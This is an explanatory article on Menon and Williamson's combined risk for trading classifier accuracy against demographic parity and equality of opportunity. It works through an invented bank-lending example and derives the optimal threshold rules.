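# Menon and Williamson's cost-sensitive combined risk for trading accuracy against group fairness

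## Classification errors, their costs and group fairness

Menon and Williamson's combined risk is a formula for scoring a yes-or-no classifier, such as a bank's rule for granting loans. To score well, a classifier must predict the outcome it is meant to predict, and its predictions must depend little on group membership, such as race or sex. Menon and Williamson, both at the Australian National University and Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, first set out the formula in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), a preprint dated 26 May 2017. The conference version, *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018), followed at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency on 23–24 February 2018. Researchers in fairness-aware learning had until then mostly argued over what a perfectly fair classifier is and how to train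 one, while Menon and Williamson studied how much accuracy a classifier loses by being fairer.

### A bank and its applicants

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants and must accept or refuse each one. The target variable, Y, is 1 for an applicant who would repay the loan and 0 for one who would default. The sensitive variable, Ȳ, is the applicant's group, either 1 or 0. Group 1 has 600 applicants and group 0 has 400. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the bank knows only one other thing about each applicant, the length of their savings record.

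| Savings record | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 0 | Share who would repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 300 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Short | 200 | 100 | 0.8 |
| None | 100 | 200 | 0.4 |

The last column is the class-probability η, the probability that Y = 1 given what the bank knows about a person. In this invented population η is the same for both groups, so someone with a short record has an 80% chance of repaying in either one. The groups differ only in how much saving their members have done, so 78% of group 1 would repay, compared with 62.5% of group 0. Overall, 720 of the 1,000 people would repay, so the base rate π is 0.72. The sensitive variable has its own class-probability η̄ and base rate π̄. Of the 400 people with long records, 300 are in group 1, so η̄ is 0.75 for them. It is 0.67 for people with short records and 0.33 for those with none. The base rate π̄ is 0.6.

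A classifier f turns what the bank knows about a person, x, into a decision. Menon and Williamson let f(x) be any number from 0 to 1 and read it as the probability of a yes. They call this a randomised classifier. If f = 0.5 for applicants with short records, the bank would toss a coin for each of them. Few banks would want to do this, but allowing it makes the mathematics easier, because a randomised rule can reach acceptance rates that no rule without randomness can.

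The rule "lend to anyone with savings" leads to two kinds of mistake. The bank turns away 120 of the 720 people who would repay, because they have no savings, for a false-negative rate (FNR) of 120/720, or 0.17. It also lends to 100 of the 280 people who would default, for a false-positive rate (FPR) of 100/280, or 0.36.

### What each mistake costs

Plain accuracy counts both mistakes alike, which makes no sense for a lender. A default can swallow the whole loan, while a refused good customer costs the bank only the profit it would have made. The cost-sensitive risk therefore charges c for each false positive and 1 − c for each false negative, and averages over the population:

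CS(f; c) = π(1 − c)FNR + (1 − π)c FPR

With c = 0.75, a default costs three times as much as a lost customer. The savings rule has a risk of (0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 100)/1,000 = 0.105. The risk is 0.12 for lending only to people with long records, 0.18 for refusing everyone and 0.21 for accepting everyone.

The best rule for any c has a simple form. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that one should make whichever prediction has the lower expected cost, given the probabilities for the case at hand. For the risk above, the argument takes two lines, in which E means the average over all applicants:

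CS(f; c) = E[(1 − c) η(x)(1 − f(x)) + c(1 − η(x)) f(x)]

= (1 − c)π + E[(c − η(x)) f(x)]

The bank's decisions do not affect the first term of the second line. In the other term, each applicant contributes c − η(x) if the bank accepts them and nothing if it refuses. So the bank should accept when η(x) is above c and refuse when it is below. When the two are equal, either decision is optimal. At c = 0.75, the bank lends to the people with η of 0.9 and 0.8 but not to those with 0.4, as under the savings rule.

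The threshold is often far from one half. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment that the card company may be right to refuse even though it is most likely legitimate. Elkan also discusses a dataset of German loan applicants in which a default has a cost of 5 and a lost good customer has a cost of 1. These costs give c = 5/6, or about 0.83, so a bank that adopted them would turn away the applicants with short records even though four in five would repay.

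Elkan objects to those German costs because they charge 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. He compares one customer of each possible sort (good and accepted, good and refused, bad and accepted, bad and refused) with four good customers who all get loans. The two cases differ by 8 in cash, but by only 6 in the German table. The cost-sensitive risk above is built the same way, with no cost for correct decisions. This doesn't affect the choice among classifiers, because the faulty accounting adds exactly 1 for every good customer, whatever the bank decides, and every classifier is applied to the same customers. It would mislead someone who read the risk as a sum of money and compared it between two banks with different customers.

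Elkan also shows why one number is enough to describe the costs. A cost table for two predictions and two outcomes has four entries, but the decision depends only on the threshold they produce. When correct decisions cost nothing, this threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs.

In practice the bank does not know the true probabilities. Elkan advises training a model on the data as they come, using it to estimate η, and then applying the threshold. A common alternative at the time was to duplicate or discard training examples until the algorithm's built-in threshold of one half gave the desired decisions, but Elkan argues that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. Elkan's advice depends on decent probability estimates, which not every method produces. Naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat a person's features as independent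 within each class, tend to rank people correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For these, Elkan suggests finding a suitable threshold by experiment.

Menon and Williamson also use a balanced version of the cost-sensitive risk, (1 − c)FNR + c FPR, which ignores how common each class is. At c = 0.5 it becomes the balanced error, the average of the two error rates. Labelling every applicant "will repay" gives 72% accuracy in this population but a balanced error of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

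### Comparing the two groups

Nothing so far involves Ȳ. Under the savings rule, the bank accepts 500 of the 600 people in group 1 (83%) and 200 of the 400 in group 0 (50%).

Demographic parity requires these two rates to be equal. Menon and Williamson use it as their main notion of perfect fairness because it had been studied the most, though they note that it has known deficiencies. One is that a bank can satisfy it by refusing everybody.

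Equality of opportunity requires equal acceptance rates only among the people who would repay. The savings rule also fails this test. The bank accepts 430 of the 470 people in group 1 who would repay (91%), but only 170 of the 250 in group 0 (68%). A lender may find this standard more reasonable because it does not require loans to people who will default, but one can check it only with a trustworthy record of who would have repaid.

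Few real classifiers meet either standard exactly, so Menon and Williamson use two measures of how far a classifier falls short of demographic parity. The mean difference is the acceptance rate of group 0 minus that of group 1, here 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, and is zero under parity. (This follows the 2018 paper; the 2017 preprint subtracts in the opposite order.) The disparate-impact factor is the first rate divided by the second, here 0.50/0.83 = 0.6, and is 1 under parity.

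The two measures can rank classifiers differently, so any statement of how much accuracy must be given up for fairness has to specify the measure. Suppose the bank adopts the German costs and lends only to people with long records. It now accepts half of group 1 and a quarter of group 0. The mean difference shrinks to −0.25, which is an improvement, but the disparate-impact factor falls to 0.5, which is worse.

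The ratio became popular through American employment law. According to Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, a panel of 32 professionals drew up the 80% rule in 1971 for California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, which published it in state guidelines in October 1972. It became federal policy on 25 August 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted it in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978).

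Under the text published by the EEOC (2024), a selection rate for any group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will generally count as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to show that its selection procedure is valid for the job. Agencies may also find adverse impact above four-fifths if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. They may decline to find it below four-fifths if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual.

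The bank's factor of 0.6 would fall well short of 0.8, though the guidelines cover hiring and promotion, not loans. Computer scientists have often overlooked such limits. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, describe how many of them cite the ratio as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that the field turned one part of disparate-impact law into a metric for the whole. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the commission planned to rescind the guidelines by a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Rescission would not change the factor's mathematical meaning, and 0.8 is one of many possible levels of fairness.

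### Why deleting the sensitive variable is not enough

An obvious remedy is to keep the group out of the bank's files. But the savings rule never used it. The bank looked only at savings records and still accepted 83% of one group and 50% of the other, because the records themselves carry information about the group. Menon and Williamson make the same point in a sentence, citing work from 2008 by Pedreschi and colleagues. For a classifier that does not see Ȳ, one can write the mean difference in the same form as the risk above:

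mean difference = E[(π̄ − η̄(x)) f(x)] / (π̄(1 − π̄))

Each accepted applicant moves the total by an amount that depends on how far η̄(x) lies from the base rate. If savings were unrelated to the group, η̄ would be 0.6 for everyone and every rule based on savings would treat the groups alike on average. Here, accepting someone with a long record (η̄ = 0.75) lowers the mean difference, and accepting someone with no savings (η̄ = 0.33) raises it. A real bank holds far more data, such as addresses, employers and schooling, from which a model may be able to guess the group quite well.

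Deleting the group variable can even make parity add more to the risk. Suppose the bank in the example must reach exact demographic parity, still with c = 0.75. If it may use the group, its lowest-risk policy is to accept people with long records from group 1 and people with long or short records from group 0. It then accepts half of each group, and its risk rises from 0.105 to 0.115. If it may use only savings, it has to offset its loans to savers with loans to people without savings, who are mostly in group 0 and of whom 60% default. To lend to every applicant with a long record, for instance, it would have to lend to at least three-quarters of those with no savings. With c = 0.75, the losses from any such mixture exceed the gains, so the lowest-risk rule with equal acceptance rates is to lend to nobody, at a risk of 0.18. Parity therefore adds 0.010 to the bank's risk when it can use the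 group and 0.075 when it cannot. However, the policy that uses the group gives different answers to two people with identical short records because of their group, which many people would call unfair in itself.

With three kinds of applicant, one can work out by hand how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness. Menon and Williamson studied the general problem. They asked how accurate a classifier can be at a given level of fairness, and what form the most accurate one takes, in particular whether it is still a threshold on η, as in Elkan's rule. They treated unfairness as a separate prediction problem, with a second cost-sensitive risk for predicting Ȳ, and subtracted a multiple of that risk from the first.

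## The combined risk and the fairness measures it can express

The savings rule never uses an applicant's group, but an outsider who saw only the bank's decisions could still make a decent guess at it. Suppose the outsider guesses group 1 for everyone the bank accepts and group 0 for everyone it refuses. The guess is right for 500 people in group 1 and 200 in group 0, or 70% of all applicants, compared with 60% for always guessing group 1. Menon and Williamson measure unfairness by how well such guesses do. A yes to someone in group 0 counts as a false positive and a no to someone in group 1 as a false negative, so these guesses have a cost-sensitive risk of their own. The combined risk is

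CS(f; D, c) − λ CS(f; D̄, c̄)

D is the joint distribution of what the bank knows about a person and the target variable, repayment. D̄ replaces the target variable with the sensitive variable, the person's group. The target cost c weights mistakes about repayment, and the sensitive cost c̄ weights mistakes about the group. The bank looks for the classifier with the lowest combined risk.

The sensitive risk is subtracted because it should be high, meaning that a fair classifier's predictions reveal little about group membership, while the target risk should be low. Menon and Williamson note that this is unusual. Trade-offs between two risks normally add them, since both should be small.

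Take c = 0.75 and, for a reason explained below, c̄ = 0.6. The savings rule has a target risk of 0.105 and a sensitive risk of 0.16. The stricter rule, lending only to people with long records, has risks of 0.12 and 0.18. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.025 and 0.030, so the savings rule has the lower total. With λ = 0.9, they are −0.039 and −0.042, so the bank should switch to the stricter rule, which has the smaller mean difference. The negative totals have no special meaning, because only the ranking of classifiers matters.

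The preprint starts with a more general problem, in which the fairness measure can be any function of the two error rates and the base rate. Menon and Williamson then focus on cost-sensitive risks because two measures already in use, the mean difference and the disparate-impact factor, reduce to them.

### All applicants, or only those who would repay

Let r₁ and r₀ be the bank's acceptance rates in groups 1 and 0. The condition r₁ = r₀ is demographic parity if D̄ covers all applicants, and equality of opportunity if D̄ covers only those with Y = 1. The rest of the sensitive risk stays the same, and the target risk still covers all 1,000 applicants. The proofs below hold for any D̄, so each applies to both notions of fairness.

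For the savings rule, restricting D̄ to the 720 people who would repay shrinks the mean difference from −0.33 to −0.23 and raises the disparate-impact factor from 0.6 to 0.74.

The meaning of equality of opportunity depends on which outcome is labelled 1. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, apply the combined risk to 150,000 consumer credit records in which Y = 1 means that the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Their sensitive variable is whether the borrower is at least 25. Equality of opportunity in their study therefore means that the model flags future defaulters at the same rate in both age groups. A lender worried that reliable young borrowers are treated unfairly would need to restrict D̄ to people who did not default.

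### The mean difference

For guesses about the group, the false-positive rate is r₀ and the false-negative rate is 1 − r₁. The mean difference then takes four steps:

mean difference = r₀ − r₁

= FPR − (1 − FNR)

= FNR + FPR − 1

= 2 × (½ FNR + ½ FPR) − 1

= 2 CSbal(f; D̄, 1/2) − 1

CSbal is the balanced cost-sensitive risk, which is the balanced error when the cost is 1/2. When used to guess the group, the savings rule has a balanced error of (0.17 + 0.50)/2 = 0.33, which gives a mean difference of −0.33, as before. Exact parity corresponds to a balanced error of 1/2, the same as random guessing.

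Since this is an equation, balanced error and mean difference rank classifiers in the same order. For any lower limit τ, the mean difference is at least τ exactly when the balanced error is at least (1 + τ)/2. A bank that will let group 0 fall behind by at most 0.1 sets τ = −0.1 and needs a balanced error of at least 0.45.

The 2017 preprint gets this limit wrong. It defines the mean difference as r₁ − r₀, which equals 1 − 2 CSbal(f; D̄, 1/2), so the balanced error falls as the mean difference rises. But the second line of its Lemma 2 has both quantities at or above their limits. The savings rule is a counterexample, with a mean difference of 0.33 under the preprint's definition, which is above τ = 0.2. The lemma implies that its balanced error is at least 0.4, but it is 0.33. The inequality for the balanced error should point the other way. Menon and Williamson call this step of the proof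 trivial and don't write it out. The subtraction they adopted in 2018 fixes the problem because both quantities then rise together.

A linear measure also works well when group records are unreliable. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), with Menon among them, show that if each recorded group is a mixture of the two true groups, one can still use the mean difference and only has to change the tolerance. Suppose 10% of the people recorded in group 1 belong to group 0, and 20% of those recorded in group 0 belong to group 1. If these errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the recorded difference is (1 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 0.7 times the true one. A bank that wants a true gap of at most 0.10 can do this by keeping the recorded gap to at most 0.07.

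### The disparate-impact factor

A ratio takes a little more work. Suppose the bank accepts at least one person from group 1, so that the ratio exists, and requires it to be at least τ. Each line below is equivalent to the one before it:

r₀ / r₁ ≥ τ

FPR ≥ τ(1 − FNR)

τ FNR + FPR ≥ τ

[τ/(1 + τ)] FNR + [1/(1 + τ)] FPR ≥ τ/(1 + τ)

κ FNR + (1 − κ) FPR ≥ κ, where κ = τ/(1 + τ)

CSbal(f; D̄, 1 − κ) ≥ κ

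Dividing by 1 + τ in the fourth line makes the two weights add up to one, as they must in a cost-sensitive risk. For the four-fifths threshold, τ = 0.8 and κ = 0.8/1.8 = 0.444. A false positive then has weight 0.556 and a false negative 0.444, and a classifier meets the threshold exactly when its balanced risk is at least 0.444.

| Bank's rule | Accepted, group 1 | Accepted, group 0 | Mean difference | Disparate-impact factor | CSbal at cost 0.556 |
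| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long or short record | 83% | 50% | −0.33 | 0.6 | 0.352 |
| Long record only | 50% | 25% | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.361 |
| No savings only | 17% | 50% | +0.33 | 3 | 0.648 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.556 |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined | 0.444 |

The savings rule and the long-record rule both have risks below 0.444, which is correct because their ratios are below 0.8. But the long-record rule has the higher risk of the two even though its ratio is worse. The risk therefore correctly separates classifiers with ratios above 0.8 from those below, but it does not measure the ratio itself. Menon and Williamson note this limitation.

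The reason is clear from rearranging the last line of the proof:

CSbal(f; D̄, 1 − κ) − κ = (r₀ − τ r₁)/(1 + τ)

The right-hand side's sign shows whether the ratio reaches τ, but its size also depends on how many people the bank accepts. A bank that accepted 8% of group 1 and 4% of group 0 would have a ratio of 0.5 but miss the limit by only 0.013.

As a result, the cost has to change with the required ratio. A bank that raises its requirement from 0.8 to 0.9 must lower the false-positive cost from 0.556 to 0.526. For the mean difference, the cost stays at 1/2 whatever gap the bank tolerates. Fixing the cost at 0.556 and only increasing λ does not, in general, find the lowest-risk classifier for each ratio.

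### Feldman and colleagues' link to the balanced error

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) had already connected the ratio to the prediction of group membership. They wanted a way to check a company's data without seeing its algorithm. They reasoned that if nobody can predict the protected group from the other data, then no algorithm restricted to that other data can treat the groups very differently. They measured predictability by the balanced error.

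Their threshold has an awkward dependence. Let β be the share of group 0 that a classifier accepts. At a ratio of exactly 0.8, it accepts β/0.8 of group 1, so the balanced error is

½ (β + 1 − β/0.8) = 1/2 − β/8

A balanced error at or below this value signals disparate impact. The threshold is 0.4375 for the savings rule, where β is 0.5, and 0.469 for the long-record rule, where β is 0.25. As β approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1/2, the balanced error of random guessing, and the test can no longer distinguish disparate impact from guessing. Feldman and colleagues saw that a company under investigation could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and not hiring them, which would lower β and make its discrimination harder to detect.

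Menon and Williamson show, without using β, that if the balanced error is below τ/2, the ratio must be below τ. A classifier with a balanced error below 0.4 therefore fails the four-fifths test. The converse doesn't hold, because a ratio below τ doesn't guarantee a balanced error below τ/2. Their example is a classifier that refuses everyone, which isn't ideal because its ratio is 0/0. If the bank instead lends to six of the 600 people in group 1 and to nobody in group 0, the ratio is 0 and the balanced error is 0.495.

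The risk with unequal costs removes the dependence on β. For the six loans it is 0.444 × 0.99 = 0.440, just below κ, so the test gives the right answer, though narrowly. The same limit applies to every classifier, so one can check a whole dataset by training a model to minimize this risk. In the bank's population the minimum is 0.352, which the savings rule attains. Since this is below 0.444, a bank that sees only savings records could breach the four-fifths threshold. On real data the risk is an estimate, so a result as close to κ as 0.440 would be weak evidence.

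### From the balanced risk to the standard one

Both reductions use the balanced risk, but the combined risk uses the standard version, because it makes the optimal classifier simpler to derive. Someone who copies the costs across unchanged will get the wrong fairness measure. To convert them, write b for the cost in the balanced risk:

CS(f; D̄, c̄) = π̄(1 − c̄) FNR + (1 − π̄)c̄ FPR

= w[(1 − b) FNR + b FPR]

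where w = π̄(1 − c̄) + (1 − π̄)c̄ and b = (1 − π̄)c̄/w

The factor w is the same for every classifier, so a suitable change in λ absorbs it. Dividing b by 1 − b and rearranging gives

c̄/(1 − c̄) = [π̄/(1 − π̄)] × [b/(1 − b)]

For the mean difference b = 1/2, the last factor is 1, and c̄ = π̄. That is why the calculation at the start of the section used 0.6, the share of applicants in group 1. For the disparate-impact factor b = 1 − κ, so b/(1 − b) = 1/τ and

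c̄/(1 − c̄) = [π̄/(1 − π̄)]/τ

With π̄ = 0.6 and τ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.5/0.8 = 1.875, and c̄ = 1.875/2.875 = 0.652. Song and colleagues write the same result as c̄ = π̄/[π̄ + (1 − π̄)τ]. At τ = 1, c̄ equals π̄ because exact parity is the same requirement under either measure.

Equality of opportunity uses the same formulas, with the share of group 1 among people with Y = 1 in place of π̄. In the bank's population this share is 470/720, or 0.653, so c̄ is 0.653 for the mean difference and about 0.70 for a ratio of 0.8. The shares can be much more lopsided in real data. Song and colleagues use credit records in which 98.6% of all borrowers and 97.8% of those who defaulted are 25 or older, so they set c̄ to 0.9784.

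The mean difference fixes c̄ at 1/2 for the balanced risk, but for the standard risk only if the groups are the same size. Menon and Williamson's remark in the preprint, just after they introduce the combined risk, that the mean difference fixes c̄ at 1/2 could therefore mislead readers. If the bank used 1/2 with the standard risk, refusing everybody would have a sensitive risk of 0.3 and accepting everybody 0.2, although both policies treat the groups identically. Any positive λ would then favour refusals for reasons unrelated to parity. At c̄ = 0.6, both policies have a sensitive risk of 0.24.

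With c̄ = π̄, the sensitive risk is just the mean difference on another scale:

CS(f; D̄, π̄) = π̄(1 − π̄)(1 + mean difference)

This makes λ easier to interpret. In the bank's population π̄(1 − π̄) is 0.24, so at λ = 0.9 a rise of 0.1 in the mean difference offsets 0.9 × 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.022 of target risk. Moving from the savings rule to the long-record rule raises the mean difference by 0.083, which offsets 0.018 of target risk, and adds only 0.015. At λ = 0.5 the same move offsets only 0.010, less than the 0.015 it adds, which is why the savings rule had the lower combined risk.

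### Classifiers that reverse the disparity

A higher sensitive risk means a fairer classifier only up to parity. Suppose the bank lends only to people without savings. It accepts 17% of group 1 and 50% of group 0, for a mean difference of +0.33 and a ratio of 3. If an outsider used these decisions to guess each person's group, the balanced error would be 0.67, which is worse than tossing a coin. But the outsider could swap every guess and do as well as under the savings rule. The decisions therefore reveal as much about the group as before, but they now disadvantage group 1 instead of group 0. A lower limit on the mean difference or the ratio, such as a ratio of at least 0.8, does not prevent this.

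Menon and Williamson call 1 − f, which swaps every yes and no given by the classifier f, an anti-classifier. To guard against such reversals, they use a symmetrised measure, which scores f by the lower of its own fairness and that of 1 − f. They add that earlier researchers working on the mean difference and the ratio had not dealt with reversals, because those researchers assumed a classifier would guess the group better than chance.

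Swapping the decisions turns each error rate into one minus itself, so

CSbal(1 − f; D̄, b) = 1 − CSbal(f; D̄, b)

A lower limit on the risks of both f and 1 − f therefore keeps the risk of f inside a band. To keep the mean difference between −0.1 and +0.1, the bank needs a balanced error between 0.45 and 0.55. For a symmetrised ratio of at least 0.8, the risk at cost 0.556 must lie between 0.444 and 0.556. Lending only to people without savings gives a risk of 0.648, which is too high.

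The preprint's other sign error concerns these swaps. It says that a classifier's mean difference changes from τ to 1 − τ, but the correct result is −τ, because the acceptance rates become 1 − r₁ and 1 − r₀ and the difference between them changes sign. The slip may have come from the balanced error, which does change to one minus its original value. The error affects the third line of the preprint's Lemma 2, which requires the symmetrised mean difference to be at least τ for τ between 0 and 1. The symmetrised value is the lower of the mean difference and its negative, so it is never positive, and no classifier can meet the requirement unless τ is 0. The band in the lemma is correct for a different condition, that the mean difference lies between −τ and τ.

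Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, avoid this problem by putting an upper limit on the larger of the two values. Song and colleagues use the 2018 subtraction but still restrict τ to values between 0 and 1 in requiring a mean difference of at least τ. Taken literally, this would require the bank to accept group 0 more often than group 1. Their value for c̄ is unaffected because it doesn't depend on τ.

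Symmetrising the ratio gives weaker protection than the name suggests. The ratio for 1 − f compares refusal rates, which are close to 100% for both groups when the bank accepts few people. Suppose it accepts 5% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. The ratio of refusal rates is 0.90/0.95 = 0.95, which is above 0.8, so the classifier passes even though group 0 gets loans at twice the rate of group 1. If the two groups are swapped, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.5 and the classifier fails. The federal guideline always compares with the highest rate, so it gives the same result in both cases. To get the same protection, a bank could add an upper limit of 1/0.8 = 1.25 on the ratio of acceptance rates.

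### Why the weight may be negative

The combined risk contains the ordinary sensitive risk rather than the symmetrised one, and Menon and Williamson handle reversals by letting λ take either sign. In constrained optimisation, the lower and upper edges of a band each have their own non-negative multiplier, and λ is the lower edge's multiplier minus the upper edge's. If the bank's most accurate classifier favours group 1 too strongly, the lower edge constrains it and λ is positive. If it favours group 0 too strongly, the upper edge constrains it and λ is negative. Yang and colleagues, who have one weight for each of several groups, allow negative weights for the same reason.

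The right sign for λ also depends on how the bank numbers its groups. Suppose it swaps the labels, so that the group with more savers becomes group 0. Now π̄ is 0.4, and the savings rule has a mean difference of +0.33. With c̄ = 0.4, the sensitive risk is 0.32 for the savings rule and 0.30 for the long-record rule. At λ = 0.9 their combined risks are −0.183 and −0.150, so the bank would stay with the savings rule, which has the larger gap. At λ = −0.9 they are 0.393 and 0.390, so it would choose the long-record rule, as it did before the swap.

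## The classifier that minimises the combined risk

Menon and Williamson directly derive the lending rule that minimises the combined risk. Comparing two rules would not tell the bank whether a third would do better. The derivation is short because each risk is a fixed number plus an average over applicants, which lets the bank decide each application separately.

### One applicant at a time

The target risk already took this form in the derivation of Elkan's threshold. The same algebra with Ȳ in place of Y gives the sensitive risk:

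CS(f; D, c) = (1 − c)π + E[(c − η(x)) f(x)]

CS(f; D̄, c̄) = (1 − c̄)π̄ + E[(c̄ − η̄(x)) f(x)]

Subtracting λ times the second line from the first leaves

combined risk = constant − E[s(x) f(x)]

where s(x) = η(x) − c − λ(η̄(x) − c̄)

The constant, (1 − c)π − λ(1 − c̄)π̄, is the same for every classifier, so the bank only has to make the average of s(x)f(x) as large as possible. It can choose f(x), from 0 to 1, separately for each kind of applicant. The best choice is f(x) = 1, a certain yes, where s(x) is positive, and f(x) = 0 where s(x) is negative. Where s(x) is zero, every choice gives the same combined risk. This result is Proposition 4 of Menon and Williamson's 2018 paper.

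Although demographic parity is a condition on whole groups, the bank can treat applicants separately because the weight λ fixes how much each acceptance's contribution to the sensitive risk counts, so the decision about one applicant doesn't depend on the decisions about others.

Equivalently, the bank accepts an applicant when the chance of repayment, η(x), is above c + λ(η̄(x) − c̄). At λ = 0 this is Elkan's rule. For positive λ, the threshold rises for people who probably belong to group 1 and falls for people who probably belong to group 0. If only the sensitive part counted, the bank would accept only people with η̄ below c̄, and all of them. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2018), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, prove that with c̄ = π̄ this extreme rule gives group 0 the largest lead in acceptance rates that any classifier can. In the bank's population, this means lending only to people without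 savings.

Now take two applicants who each have a 55% chance of repaying. The bank may not use their groups, so its classifier is attribute-blind, but their files suggest a 90% chance that the first applicant is in group 1 and a 30% chance for the second. With c = 0.5, c̄ = 0.6 and λ = 0.2, their scores are

first applicant: 0.55 − 0.5 − 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = −0.01

second applicant: 0.55 − 0.5 − 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.11

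Only the second applicant gets a loan, because the first needed a chance of repayment above 56% and the second needed one above only 44%. One in ten people with a file like the first applicant's is in group 0 but is still held to the higher threshold, which is one reason to object to judging people by proxies.

The formula also shows that no rule based on savings records, randomised or not, has a lower combined risk than the long-record rule at c = 0.75, c̄ = 0.6 and λ = 0.9. The score is positive only for a long record, at 0.015, compared with −0.010 for a short one and −0.110 for none.

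Menon and Williamson expect few applicants, if any, to be tied, meaning that s(x) is exactly zero. Ties matter more when there are only three kinds of applicant. At λ = 0.75 the score for a short record is 0.05 − 0.75 × 0.067 = 0, so 300 people are tied. Accepting them all gives the savings rule, and refusing them all gives the long-record rule. Both rules have the same combined risk, so the bank needs another reason to choose between them. Menon and Williamson suggest favouring performance on the original problem, which here would mean lending to all 300, since the savings rule has the lower target risk.

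### When the bank may use the group

An attribute-aware bank knows each applicant's group, so it has nothing to estimate: η̄ is 1 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 0. Putting these values into the formula gives a threshold for each group (Corollary 5 of the 2018 paper):

group 1: accept when η(x, 1) > c + λ(1 − c̄)

group 0: accept when η(x, 0) > c − λc̄

Here η(x, 1) and η(x, 0) are the chances of repayment given the file and the group. The two thresholds always differ by λ. If c̄ = π̄, as for the mean difference, the average of the thresholds, weighted by group size, is c, so the bank can be stricter with one group only by being more lenient with the other.

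With c = 0.75, c̄ = 0.6 and λ = 0.2, the thresholds in the bank's population are 0.83 for group 1 and 0.63 for group 0. They produce the earlier policy with exact parity, in which people with short records get loans only if they are in group 0.

The attribute-blind threshold is the average of these two thresholds, weighted by the applicant's probability of belonging to each group. With the settings used for the pair of applicants, an attribute-aware bank would use a threshold of 0.58 for group 1 and 0.38 for the other group. The first applicant is in group 1 with probability 0.9, so the blind threshold is 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.56, as before. Yang and colleagues find the same structure with several sensitive variables, where the correction is a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group.

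### Equality of opportunity

For equality of opportunity, the sensitive risk covers only people who would repay. Let q(x) be the probability that someone with file x who would repay belongs to group 1. The sensitive risk is then a constant plus an average over repayers:

E[(c̄ − q(x)) f(x) | Y = 1]

The target risk is an average over all applicants, so the bank cannot yet combine the two. It first has to rewrite the average over repayers as an average over everyone. People with long records are 40% of the bank's applicants but 50% of those who would repay, because their chance of repaying is 0.9 and the overall rate is 0.72, and 0.9/0.72 = 1.25. In general, each kind of applicant is η(x)/π times as common among repayers as among all applicants. The average above is therefore equal to

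E[(η(x)/π)(c̄ − q(x)) f(x)]

Combining the risks as before gives Proposition 6 of the 2018 paper. The bank accepts when this score is positive:

s(x) = η(x)[1 − (λ/π)(q(x) − c̄)] − c

Under equality of opportunity, the correction multiplies η(x), whereas under demographic parity it was a separate term. This is because only applicants who would repay affect equality of opportunity. An applicant with a 10% chance of repaying counts a tenth as much as one who is certain to repay, and an applicant who is certain to default doesn't count.

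If half of all applicants would repay and q is again 0.9 and 0.3, the pair of applicants score −0.016 and 0.116 under equality of opportunity, so the decisions are the same as under demographic parity. The two rules can give different decisions for people who are unlikely to repay. Suppose λ is 0.8, the other settings are unchanged, and an applicant is certainly in group 0 and has a 5% chance of repaying. The demographic parity score is 0.05 − 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.03, so the bank lends. The equality of opportunity score is 0.05 × (1 + 1.6 × 0.6) − 0.5 = −0.40, so the bank refuses.

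Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equality of opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They argued that if repayment rates differ between groups, a lender that could foresee every default and lent to exactly the people who will repay would violate demographic parity but satisfy equality of opportunity. Menon and Williamson's formula fits this argument, because under equality of opportunity someone with η = 0 has a score of −c whatever the weight, and so never gets a loan.

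If the bank may use the group, q is 1 or 0, and there are again two thresholds (Corollary 7):

group 1: accept when η(x, 1)[1 − λ(1 − c̄)/π] > c

group 0: accept when η(x, 0)[1 + λc̄/π] > c

If λ is large enough, the bracket for group 1 is zero or negative, and the bank refuses everyone in that group. For the attribute-blind case, *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) contains a similar correction for equality of opportunity. Its sign gives the best guess at a person's group, and its size reflects the confidence of that guess.

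### The plug-in method

The bank doesn't know η or η̄. Menon and Williamson propose estimating them and putting the estimates into the formula:

1. Train a model on past applicants to estimate η, the probability of repayment, from their files. Logistic regression will do.
2. Train another model on the same files to estimate η̄, the probability of belonging to group 1. For equality of opportunity, use only past applicants who repaid, so that the model estimates q.
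3. Choose c, c̄ and λ, compute each new applicant's score and lend where it is positive.
4. Measure accuracy and fairness on people held back from training, and repeat step 3 with another λ until the balance is acceptable.

Changing λ or c̄ affects only some arithmetic in step 3, so the bank can try hundreds of values without retraining either model. An attribute-aware bank can skip step 2 for either fairness notion, since it needs only one model of repayment and a threshold for each group. An attribute-blind bank needs to know which group each past applicant belonged to, but doesn't need this for new applicants.

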